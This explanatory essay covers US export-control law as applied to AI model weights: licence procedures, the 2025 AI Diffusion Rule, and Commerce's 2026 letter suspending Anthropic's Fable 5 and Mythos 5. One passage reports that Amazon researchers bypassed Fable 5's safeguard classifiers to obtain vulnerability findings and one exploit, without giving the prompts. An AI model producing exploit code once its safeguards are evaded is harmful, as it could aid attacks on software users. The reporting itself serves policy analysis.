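# Export Controls on AI Model Weights and Which Agencies Should Decide Them

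## How export controls work and who takes part in them

Export controls are laws that require companies and people to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or people. Governments wrote most of them for weapons and for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications, such as machine tools, microchips and encryption software. Since 2025 the United States has tried to apply them to artificial intelligence models, first through a general rule on model weights and then, in June 2026, through a letter to a single company, Anthropic. Much of the argument over these steps is about who in government should decide on them. Some people would leave the decision to the departments responsible for security. Others want agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and scientific research to have a say as well. Still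 others think the government should not control published weights at all.

### Weights and hosted models

A current AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers little by little until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* defines weights as the numerical parameters a model learns in training, and says that the weights and the model's architecture (the plan for how the numbers combine) together are the entire functioning model. Anyone who has both can run the model on a powerful enough computer with ordinary software, without anything more from the developer.

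A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive from an electronics shop.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and sells access over the internet, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's. The developer's computers run the model on the customer's prompt and send back the answer, so the customer never receives the weights.

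A developer that hosts its own model can refuse customers, watch for misuse, repair a faulty safeguard or shut off the whole service, as Anthropic did for all its users worldwide when the June 2026 letter covered two of its models. A developer cannot do any of this with open weights, because each download puts a complete copy on a machine it cannot reach. Whoever holds a copy can run it offline, retrain it to stop refusing certain requests, and pass it on. The developer can take the file off its own website, but anyone who has already downloaded it can post it again. A government can punish someone for sending a copy abroad but cannot bring the copy back, so a control on weights can keep a model in the country only if it takes effect before the model is first released or stolen.

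Someone with only hosted access can still copy some of a model's capabilities through distillation, which means sending the model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract capabilities this way. Distillation produces an imitation, while someone who copies the weights has the model itself. Distillation also takes many queries, and the developer can look for the pattern and close the accounts.

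### The statute, the regulations and the list

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) governs American dual-use exports. It gives the President broad power over them and, unlike the statutes before it, has no expiration date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes. The Secretary of Commerce handles the daily work through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

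Congress opened the Act with a statement of policy, section 4811 in title 50 of the U.S. Code. The United States is to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only as far as necessary for national security, foreign policy or international obligations. Officials must keep evaluating how the controls affect American leadership in science and technology and the competitiveness of American firms. Congress listed the protection of human rights among the foreign policy aims that controls may serve, and warned that controls by one country alone work less well on items widely available from foreign sources. The section's last paragraph permits officials to use the Act's powers only to further all these objectives.

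The statute already lists economic, scientific and human-rights concerns as things to consider, but it gives much less detail about who in government should raise them.

BIS lists the items it controls in the Commerce Control List and gives each entry a five-character Export Control Classification Number. The first digit gives the broad category (3 is electronics, 5 covers telecommunications and information security), the letter gives the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology), and the last three digits identify the entry. Encryption software, for instance, is 5D002. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on why BIS controls it, where it is going, who will use it and for what, and many shipments qualify for a standing exception. Items that are covered by the regulations but not on the list are classified as EAR99 and can usually be exported without a licence.

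The January 2025 rule would have created a classification number for model weights, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. BIS also has a holding category, 0Y521, for items it wants to control before it settles on a permanent entry. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), suggests that BIS could use 0Y521 for AI models once it knows which technical parameters concern it, so that all developers would see the same threshold.

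### What counts as an export

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act, an "item" is a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" includes information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. Exports include any shipment or transmission of an item out of the country, in any manner. A developer that sends a weight file to a data centre in Toronto has exported it, and so has an employee who flies there with the file on a laptop. The controls still apply after the item leaves the country. Sending it on from Canada to a third country is a "reexport", and a change of user or use inside Canada is an "in-country transfer".

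Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and *Export*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

If BIS put a California laboratory's weights on its list and required a licence to export them to India, the laboratory would need a licence before giving a copy to an engineer with Indian citizenship who works there on a visa. Giving her the copy would count as an export to India, even if neither she nor the file left the building. If she became a permanent resident of Canada, the laboratory would instead have to check whether exporting the weights to Canada requires a licence. If she obtained a US green card, the laboratory would no longer need a licence to give her the weights, because US permanent residents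 are not foreign persons under the Act.

Under BIS's instructions for such cases, *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), each application covers one person, so a laboratory with two hundred foreign researchers with access to its weights could face two hundred applications. The employer sends the person's passport, visa and résumé, an account of exactly what the person will do with the technology, a short statement on whether something comparable is available abroad, and its plan for keeping the technology from staff without permission. BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions, which normally include a yearly report. The same guidance covers foreign students in joint research when there are restrictions on publishing the results.

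Whether a foreigner who only chats with a hosted model receives a "release" of it depends on how the term is defined. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Release* provision, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes either on in speech or writing. Using a password or key to bring about a release needs the same authorisation as the export itself. BIS used to hold that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code, and according to Mayer Brown it took this position in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. The Anthropic letter rested on the view that BIS already had that power.

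The position on the weights themselves is firmer, though some doubt remains. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form a machine executes. Weights don't closely resemble either form of code, and nobody writes them and hardly anybody can read them. Harvard Law Review, following the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, treats them as the technology itself, so giving someone access to them is probably a release. If a court decided that weights are more like object code, the laboratory in California could freely show them to its Indian engineer, but sending them to India would still be an export.

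### The published exclusion

Under section 734.7 of the EAR (eCFR, *Published*), unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the regulations once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. This includes books in open libraries, talks at conferences open to the interested public, and files on internet sites that anyone can visit.

If a company posts a model's weights on a public website, free for anyone to download and share, neither the company nor a user in Shanghai who downloads them needs a licence. BIS applies the same idea to ordinary software, and its encryption guidance gives free apps posted online as a common example of a publicly available item. This exclusion matters more for open-weight models than any other sentence in the regulations, because it removes them from export controls just when they spread furthest.

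The exclusion has exceptions. Published encryption software under 5D002 remains subject to the regulations unless its source code meets separate conditions. So do computer files that are ready for a 3D printer or machine tool to make a firearm or its frame or receiver, even if they are posted on an open website. BIS can therefore keep a published digital file under control when it thinks the file dangerous enough, and it would probably need to add a similar paragraph to cover published weights. The exclusion applies only to what a developer has already made available, or has submitted with a view to publication in certain ways, such as to a journal or to researchers doing fundamental research. On the face of the text, weights that remain on a company's servers are unpublished.

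Congress added a limit that BIS cannot change by regulation. Section 4813(b), which follows *Authority of the President* in the U.S. Code, bars the use of ECRA to control exports that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 puts beyond the President's emergency powers, including "informational materials". Section 4813(b) explicitly includes this limit, and section 4817 repeats it for emerging technologies, although Harvard Law Review describes the EAR as lacking it. It is much less clear whether a file of weights is informational material in this sense.

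### Licence applications

The government can place a model under export controls, or decide who may have it, by reviewing licence applications, identifying emerging technologies, or sending letters to individual companies. Different officials take part in each procedure.

The rules for reviewing license applications are the most detailed. President Clinton set them in Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). Later orders amended it, and Congress wrote into ECRA that licensing should be consistent with the order's procedures. BIS receives the applications. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any they wish, and BIS may send applications to other agencies where it sees fit. The order gave the same right of review to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which BIS's rules still name even though the government merged it into the State Department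 in 1999.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* rules also set out what each department looks for. Defense concentrates on national security, regional stability and encryption, and Energy on nuclear proliferation. State covers the widest range of concerns, including missiles, terrorism, sanctions and crime control. The Justice Department takes part only in reviews involving encryption or equipment for secret wiretapping. The rules do not call for its antitrust or civil-rights lawyers to take part.

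When the departments disagree, the case climbs through a series of committees:

| Stage | Who takes part | How it ends | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | BIS | BIS approves, returns or refers the application, or announces that it intends to deny it | 9 days from registration |
| Departmental review | State, Defense, Energy, and any agency to which BIS refers the case | Each recommends approval or denial | 30 days from referral |
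| Operating Committee | Officials of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy; the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA without a vote | The chair, whom Commerce appoints, decides | 14 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries of the same four departments, with Commerce in the chair; the Joint Chiefs and the CIA without a vote | Majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
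| Export Administration Review Board | The four secretaries, with Commerce in the chair; the heads of the Joint Chiefs and of central intelligence without a vote | Majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| President | The President | The President decides | The order sets none |

The periods add up to 90 days, which is also the order's overall limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. The wait can be longer because the count pauses while the applicant supplies missing information, officials check the foreign buyer, or the government seeks assurances from another government or consults its partners.

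Several rules make a decision more likely than a stalemate. A department that misses its 30-day deadline is treated as having no objection. A department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite both the statute and the regulation it relies on. A Senate-confirmed official must sign any appeal from the Bureau of Industry and Security's Operating Committee, and the head of the department must sign any appeal from the Advisory Committee, so junior officials cannot escalate a case on their own. Applicants can speak in person at an open session, and the chair of the Operating Committee considers what they say.

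The chair of that committee normally decides alone, after considering the departments' recommendations. ECRA makes an exception for disputes over emerging or foundational technology, which Section 4822 allows the committee to settle by majority vote. If BIS treated model weights as such a technology, State, Defense and Energy could together outvote Commerce at the first stage, without an appeal.

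Other agencies take part mostly by invitation. Each of the three committees "may invite" them when it is considering matters of interest to them, but the order gives them no vote. Under the Federal Register text, however, the Secretary of Commerce "shall" refer a licensing matter to the Review Board if the head of any department or agency with an interest in it asks. The Board must then consider the domestic economy alongside foreign policy, national security and the spread of weapons. On paper, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission could probably use this provision to force a cabinet-level discussion of a licence for a model. But the chair would first have to know about the application, and the order does not require Commerce to tell these other agencies about it.

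### Emerging technologies under section 4817

Licence review applies only to items that are already controlled. In section 4817 of the U.S. Code, Congress set out a way to impose controls on new technologies. The President must establish and lead "a regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security and that certain existing control lists do not already cover. The President must coordinate with the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State "and the heads of other Federal agencies as appropriate".

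The dispute over a wider review concerns the words "as appropriate." Section 4817 neither defines "appropriate" nor lists which other agencies might take part. If the President thinks that AI weights raise questions of competition or civil rights, the President can invite the agencies that deal with them without any new law. The President can also leave those agencies out, and the text gives them no ground for complaint.

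About substance the section is more exact. The process must draw on public and classified information, on reviews of foreign investment and on the advice of Commerce's technical advisory committees. And it must take into account:

- how far foreign countries are developing the technology themselves;
- what the controls may do to its development in the United States;
- how effective the controls would be at limiting its spread to foreign countries.

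These are the right questions to ask about model weights. The second concerns research and industry, which the National Science Foundation, for example, might know more about than the Defense Department. Congress required an answer but did not say who should supply it. The list omits competition among American firms and the rights of people who use a technology, although the Act's opening policy statement touches on competitiveness abroad and human rights.

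The process must also "include a notice and comment period", in which the government announces what it is considering and lets companies, universities and anyone else respond. This is the only step in creating a new control where outsiders have a right to be heard. A science agency with no formal role in the decision could at least read the proposal and comment.

Once a technology has been identified, the Secretary of Commerce must establish appropriate controls on it. The Secretary may set the level of control in coordination with Defense, State and other agencies as appropriate; Energy, which is named at the identification stage, is not named here. In choosing the level, the Secretary must consider which countries already face restrictions, who would use the technology and for what. The controls must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo. Licence applications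 then go through the committees of the 1995 order, and the Secretary must also take account of what the Director of National Intelligence reports about any threat.

The section also requires the Secretary of State to propose each identified technology to the international bodies in which governments coordinate their control lists. If such a body has not added the technology after three years, officials may determine whether national security still warrants a unilateral U.S. control. The section also assigns work to an outside panel, the Emerging Technology and Research Advisory Committee, which should meet at least every 120 days with someone from each agency in the process present.

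Subsection (b)(1) allows Commerce to act through "interim controls", for example by informing one person that an export needs a licence, but only for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out the interagency process and the comment period. Read literally, this means Commerce must identify the technology before it imposes an interim control. The counterargument is that an interim measure is of little use if months of consultation must come first. The literal reading seems stronger, since Congress could easily have left out the reference to subsection (a). The question became important in 2026, and in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) four members of the House, two from each party, asked Commerce whether it had complied with the process before it acted against Anthropic's models and, if not, by what authority it had bypassed that process.

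### Is-informed letters

Commerce can skip these steps by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS tells the firm that it now needs a licence for a particular item or transaction. The general authority for these letters is section 4813(a)(15) of the U.S. Code, under which Commerce maintains processes to inform persons of a licence requirement, either by individual notice or by amending a regulation. The EAR also contains more specific versions of this power. Section 744.22(b), for example, lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

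The letters are confidential, though companies or newspapers sometimes disclose them. Before 2026, Commerce used them mainly for hardware. According to the legal forum Just Security, it had sent them fairly regularly to control exports of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Letters are attractive for this purpose because they can stop a shipment the same day, while a rule takes months and gives buyers time to stock up.

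Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters need no formal sign-off from State, Defense or Energy (S&P Global, 2026). For the letters, Kessler said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a licence. The letter to Anthropic had gone through no interagency review. When asked who had assessed the danger, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

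The opening of section 4813 requires the Secretary to carry out a list of tasks "in consultation with" State, Defense, Energy and other agencies as appropriate. One of those tasks is maintaining processes to inform persons. Kessler's practice is consistent with the statute if the duty to consult covers only the design of the process, but hard to reconcile with it if the duty covers each letter. Even on the stricter reading, Commerce would have to consult the other departments but would not need their consent.

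The other departments take part later, if a company that has received a letter applies for a licence. The application then goes through the ordinary review, with its committees and its 90 days. State, Defense and Energy thus get a formal say over exceptions to a control that they may have had no part in imposing. The quickest and most drastic of the three procedures therefore involves the fewest agencies, and people who want security agencies to decide have as much reason to object to that as people who want the Federal Trade Commission to take part.

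### Courts and public comment

For most federal regulations, the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to publish proposed rules, take comments and give reasons, and it lets people ask courts to set aside arbitrary decisions. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure*, exempts functions exercised under the export-control part of ECRA from that law's rulemaking provisions and its chapter on judicial review, with narrow exceptions for penalty and anti-boycott cases.

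The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2000) shows that the Export Administration Act of 1979 contained the same exemption. But in that act Congress also declared its intent that, where practicable, the government should issue new controls in proposed form with a meaningful opportunity for public comment. Section 4821 has no such declaration. It does require the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR, but this requirement doesn't cover a letter to one company, because the letter doesn't amend the regulations.

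The comment period in section 4817 still applies, because ECRA itself requires it, independently of the Administrative Procedure Act. It is harder to enforce, because a company that believes Commerce ignored the duty cannot bring the usual kind of suit. The 1995 order does not help, because under its final section it creates no right enforceable against the government. The company can still claim that officials exceeded the powers Congress gave them or violated the Constitution. Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer sued in June 2026 partly on the first of these grounds. Such claims are narrow, because the plaintiff has to show that the government lacked the power to act, not just that it used the power badly.

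In March 2025 the State Department tried to widen the executive branch's freedom further by declaring that all agency efforts to control international trade are a "foreign affairs function", which the Administrative Procedure Act already exempts from its rulemaking requirements. *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025), in Export Compliance Daily, reports lawyers' view that the courts will make the final decision on whether trade controls qualify. The declaration changes little for controls under ECRA, because section 4821 had already removed those requirements.

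Courts have a limited role in export-control decisions and public comment is rare, so most of the checking has to happen inside the government before a decision is made. This is why it matters so much who takes part.

### Commerce's own seat

That list includes civilian agencies as well as military and intelligence ones. The Commerce Department, whose general business is to promote American industry, runs the system. It receives the applications, chairs all three committees and signs the letters. Its standards institute, a scientific body, provides the technical judgement on AI models. Under the U.S. Code's *Administration of export controls*, the President is to rely on Commerce together with Defense, State, Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, so exporters' interests have had an advocate from the start. The State Department is also an advocate of sorts for human rights.

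The dispute is therefore about which other interests should have a formal seat. An exporter's interest in selling differs from the public's interest in competition among exporters, and a department that speaks for industry may hear most from its largest firms. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division protect competition, Justice's Civil Rights Division works against discrimination, and the National Science Foundation supports university research. None of them automatically has a vote on any of the committees, and section 4817 names none of them. They can take part if the President finds it appropriate or a committee invites them, and an agency head who hears of a licence case in time can ask for it to go to the Review Board.

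## How the United States has controlled AI models so far

The United States has put AI models under export control twice. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule on model weights, which it never enforced. In June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, imposed controls in a letter to Anthropic, which led the company to switch off its two newest models for everyone. Lutnick withdrew those controls after eighteen days, and BIS formally rescinded the 2025 rule in November 2026.

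### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. Most of it dealt with advanced AI chips. BIS extended its licence requirement for these chips to the whole world and set quotas for many countries. For models, the rule added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. According to a summary on JD Supra, the entry covered the "parameters" of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

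The E in 4E091 stands for technology, so the entry is good evidence that BIS classed model weights as technology, not software. That classification affects whether the deemed-export rule can apply to a laboratory's foreign staff. Mayer Brown points out, however, that BIS left open whether a whole model counts as technology.

An operation is one step of arithmetic, and the total roughly measures how much computing went into a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training data, that is 6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13), or just over 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years for this, and 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

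A developer can calculate this number before training starts, which makes it convenient for a regulation. But the threshold goes out of date. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach dangerous capabilities below it, and as budgets grow, unremarkable models exceed it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excluded all open-weight models from the control, according to its press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if their developers had used more than 10^26 operations to train them.

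The second exclusion made the control depend on which open models other developers, including foreign ones, had published. Suppose an American company had a closed model above the threshold that was slightly better than any open one. The company would have needed permission to send the weights to certain countries. If a Chinese laboratory had then released a better open model, the control would no longer have covered the American weights. This is sensible, since there is little point in restricting weights when anyone can download a better model, but it means that foreign laboratories could have loosened an American control.

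Even above the threshold, the control was fairly mild for American firms. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could send controlled weights without a licence to any country not under an arms embargo. An American developer could have put its best model in its own data centre in Brazil, as long as it met BIS's conditions for secure storage. BIS also claimed authority over some weights that foreign companies produced abroad, if those companies had used advanced chips made with American technology or equipment.

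Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

A press release does not amend a regulation, however, so the rule remained part of the regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies are deciding for themselves whether to comply, based on the risk. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to determine whether the announcement itself legally counted as a rule.

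The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule eighteen months after the announcement, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and noted that the rule "has never been enforced". The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It mostly concerns chips in foreign data centres, and BIS says the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

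When Commerce turned to Anthropic in June 2026, the regulations still contained an entry for powerful closed weights, though many lawyers already described the rule as rescinded. Reviving the entry would not have helped Commerce much, because it restricted sending the weights to another country, and Commerce wanted to stop foreigners from using a model whose weights stayed on Anthropic's servers.

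### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

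Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government helped test these safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but this claim rests on that one unnamed source.

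Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards, as Anthropic confirmed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

How the news reached the government is less certain. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it on. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, and Kessler later declined to confirm or deny this.

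The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also gives Anthropic's account, in which a tester had found a narrow bypass that revealed a few minor flaws. Sacks thought the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable.

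Anthropic later repeated the tasks from Amazon's report with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the one exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the tests are specific enough for others to repeat. The letter from Commerce contained no technical findings to compare with them.

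That letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times ran its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. The requirement applied to a Norwegian accountant in Oslo, a Norwegian student on a visa in Ohio and a Norwegian engineer on Anthropic's staff.

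Lutnick cited powers under section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which covers military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which covers interim controls for emerging technologies. Commerce had never used the ECRA power before, according to an export-control expert who spoke to Reuters.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans. It objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost every new model in the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. Some European lawmakers saw an American "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI.

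Rozenshtein warned that controls covering Anthropic's foreign employees could shut out some of the very researchers whom the company needed to fix the problem.

Some people suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon had designated it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose the same controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves a motive, and Amazon's finding gave officials a real reason to look at Fable 5. But Lutnick did not explain why the order covered only one company, so it was hard for outsiders to rule the suspicion out.

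Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the letter. Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director, joined a meeting at Commerce on 15 June, a source told Reuters. So parts of the government outside Commerce took part, at least after the models went offline.

On 26 June Lutnick eased the order in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

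Commerce released Mythos 5 first, even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Officials could vet Mythos 5's short list of users by name, while Fable 5 was open to the public and depended on its safeguards.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models and announced it in a public post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the terms, which come from a letter Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

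Anthropic says it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests from programmers. It promised to give designated government partners earlier access to models that exceed existing ones in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic describes some of these commitments as its own proposals and others as a continuation of earlier work, so Commerce did not set all of them as conditions.

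Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Commerce ended the restrictions by changing its letter rather than granting a licence, so the State, Defense and Energy officials who review licence applications never had to decide the case.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When the accountant in Oslo types a question, it travels to a data centre where Anthropic's model runs, and an answer comes back. If the data centre is in the United States, the answer leaves the country but the weights do not, and an answer is not normally the same thing as the program that produced it. Similarly, someone abroad who uses an American company's online tax service receives a completed form, not a copy of the tax software.

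Nothing crosses a border in the case of the student in Ohio, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic had released technology or source code to him. Harvard Law Review explains that BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item does not always count as a release. Being able to access a technology does not count either, since nobody has yet seen how it works. The student does not see the model's weights, code or design. BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud software, still on its website in June 2026, also suggest that nothing has been released to him.

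The June letter departed from this in two ways. Commerce treated a whole AI model as a controlled item, whereas the Diffusion Rule had covered only weights. Commerce also treated letting someone use the model as equivalent to handing it over. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as extending laws on transfers of sensitive technology to the "mere usage" of a model.

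The best legal case for the order is based on the model's answers. Under ECRA, "technology" includes information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Rozenshtein notes that the regulations already cover some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks. If a user in another country gets instructions from Fable 5 for building such software, those instructions could be controlled technology, and Anthropic has certainly sent them abroad. The same reasoning covers the student in Ohio, because the answer reveals the technology to him.

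Nobody can know in advance which questions will produce dangerous answers, so Anthropic relies on its safeguards to catch them. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government also needs to argue that these safeguards don't work well enough and that it therefore has to stop all foreign access as a precaution. The legality of the ban would then depend largely on how good the safeguards were, a technical question on which Anthropic and the government disagreed.

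Three other points favour the government. Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the regulations, so Commerce did not have to put the model on its control list first. Mayer Brown also thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Finally, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless observes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have long covered intangible technology and software. The lack of a physical shipment therefore does not decide whether the controls apply.

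Commerce could also argue that access counts as a release because a foreign laboratory could use distillation, training an imitation on enough of the model's answers that it may eventually get much of what a copy would give it. But a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, and the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. Harvard Law Review reasonably questions why the chance of extracting something by hard work should count as a release for a model when it doesn't for ordinary software.

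A different problem with the argument from answers is that Lutnick did not make it. His letter covered the models themselves. He identified no controlled item that their answers would help someone build, and he did not limit the restriction to particular kinds of answers. Answers that a model has not yet produced are also hard to treat as released, given what BIS wrote in 2016 about potential access.

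The order's reach is even harder to defend. Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence users in a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Commerce used it to stop accountants in Norway from using Anthropic's models. The government could reply, correctly, that a hostile intelligence service can open an account through a front company in Oslo, but that argument would extend a power over a few countries to the whole world. On section 4817(b)(1), Commerce has not shown that it first took the models through the interagency process.

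In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. The bill is only moderate evidence that BIS lacked power over remote access. Legislators sometimes pass bills to clarify an existing power, and a vote by one chamber doesn't establish what an earlier Congress meant.

BIS's rule of November 2026 addresses Chinese companies renting computing power in other countries, which is also a form of remote access, but it attaches the licence requirement to the chips. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China. If the data centre starts doing so later, its owner or operator may need a licence too. Both cases involve a physical American chip abroad, so BIS did not have to claim that a customer who logs in is receiving an export. It could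 not use the same method for a model that stays on a server in Virginia.

The government might instead have used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, under which the Treasury Department already bans the supply of some cloud services to Russia. That ban is a precedent for restricting a service even when no software is transferred. But the act protects informational materials, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Anthropic could have invoked the exclusion for published material, an argument Harvard Law Review considers plausible. The argument seems weak, because Anthropic had let the public use Fable 5 but had not published the weights or let anyone copy them.

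On balance, Commerce had a respectable case for requiring a licence before Anthropic gave the weights to foreign staff, and perhaps before it supplied working attack code to users in China or Russia. It had a much weaker case for barring every foreigner from using Fable 5.

### Congress and the lawsuit

Six days after the letter, two House Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, sent Lutnick twelve questions to answer by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what standard Commerce had applied and whether other developers could expect the same treatment, but avoided saying that the order was wrong.

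Besides asking about the interagency process, they asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk and the names of the officials and outside evaluators who had assessed it. They asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. They also asked whether anyone had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order, which bears on Sacks's claim that the company had refused to act.

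At the House Foreign Affairs Committee's budget hearing in July, Kessler said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about the reported call from Jassy, he replied, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he attributed that evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within Commerce.

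His answer about the process covers only half of the letter's legal basis. It fits the power over military-intelligence users much better than it fits section 4817, which has its own interagency process. Commerce might say that the power over military-intelligence users was enough by itself, but it would then have to defend a worldwide ban using a provision about a few countries.

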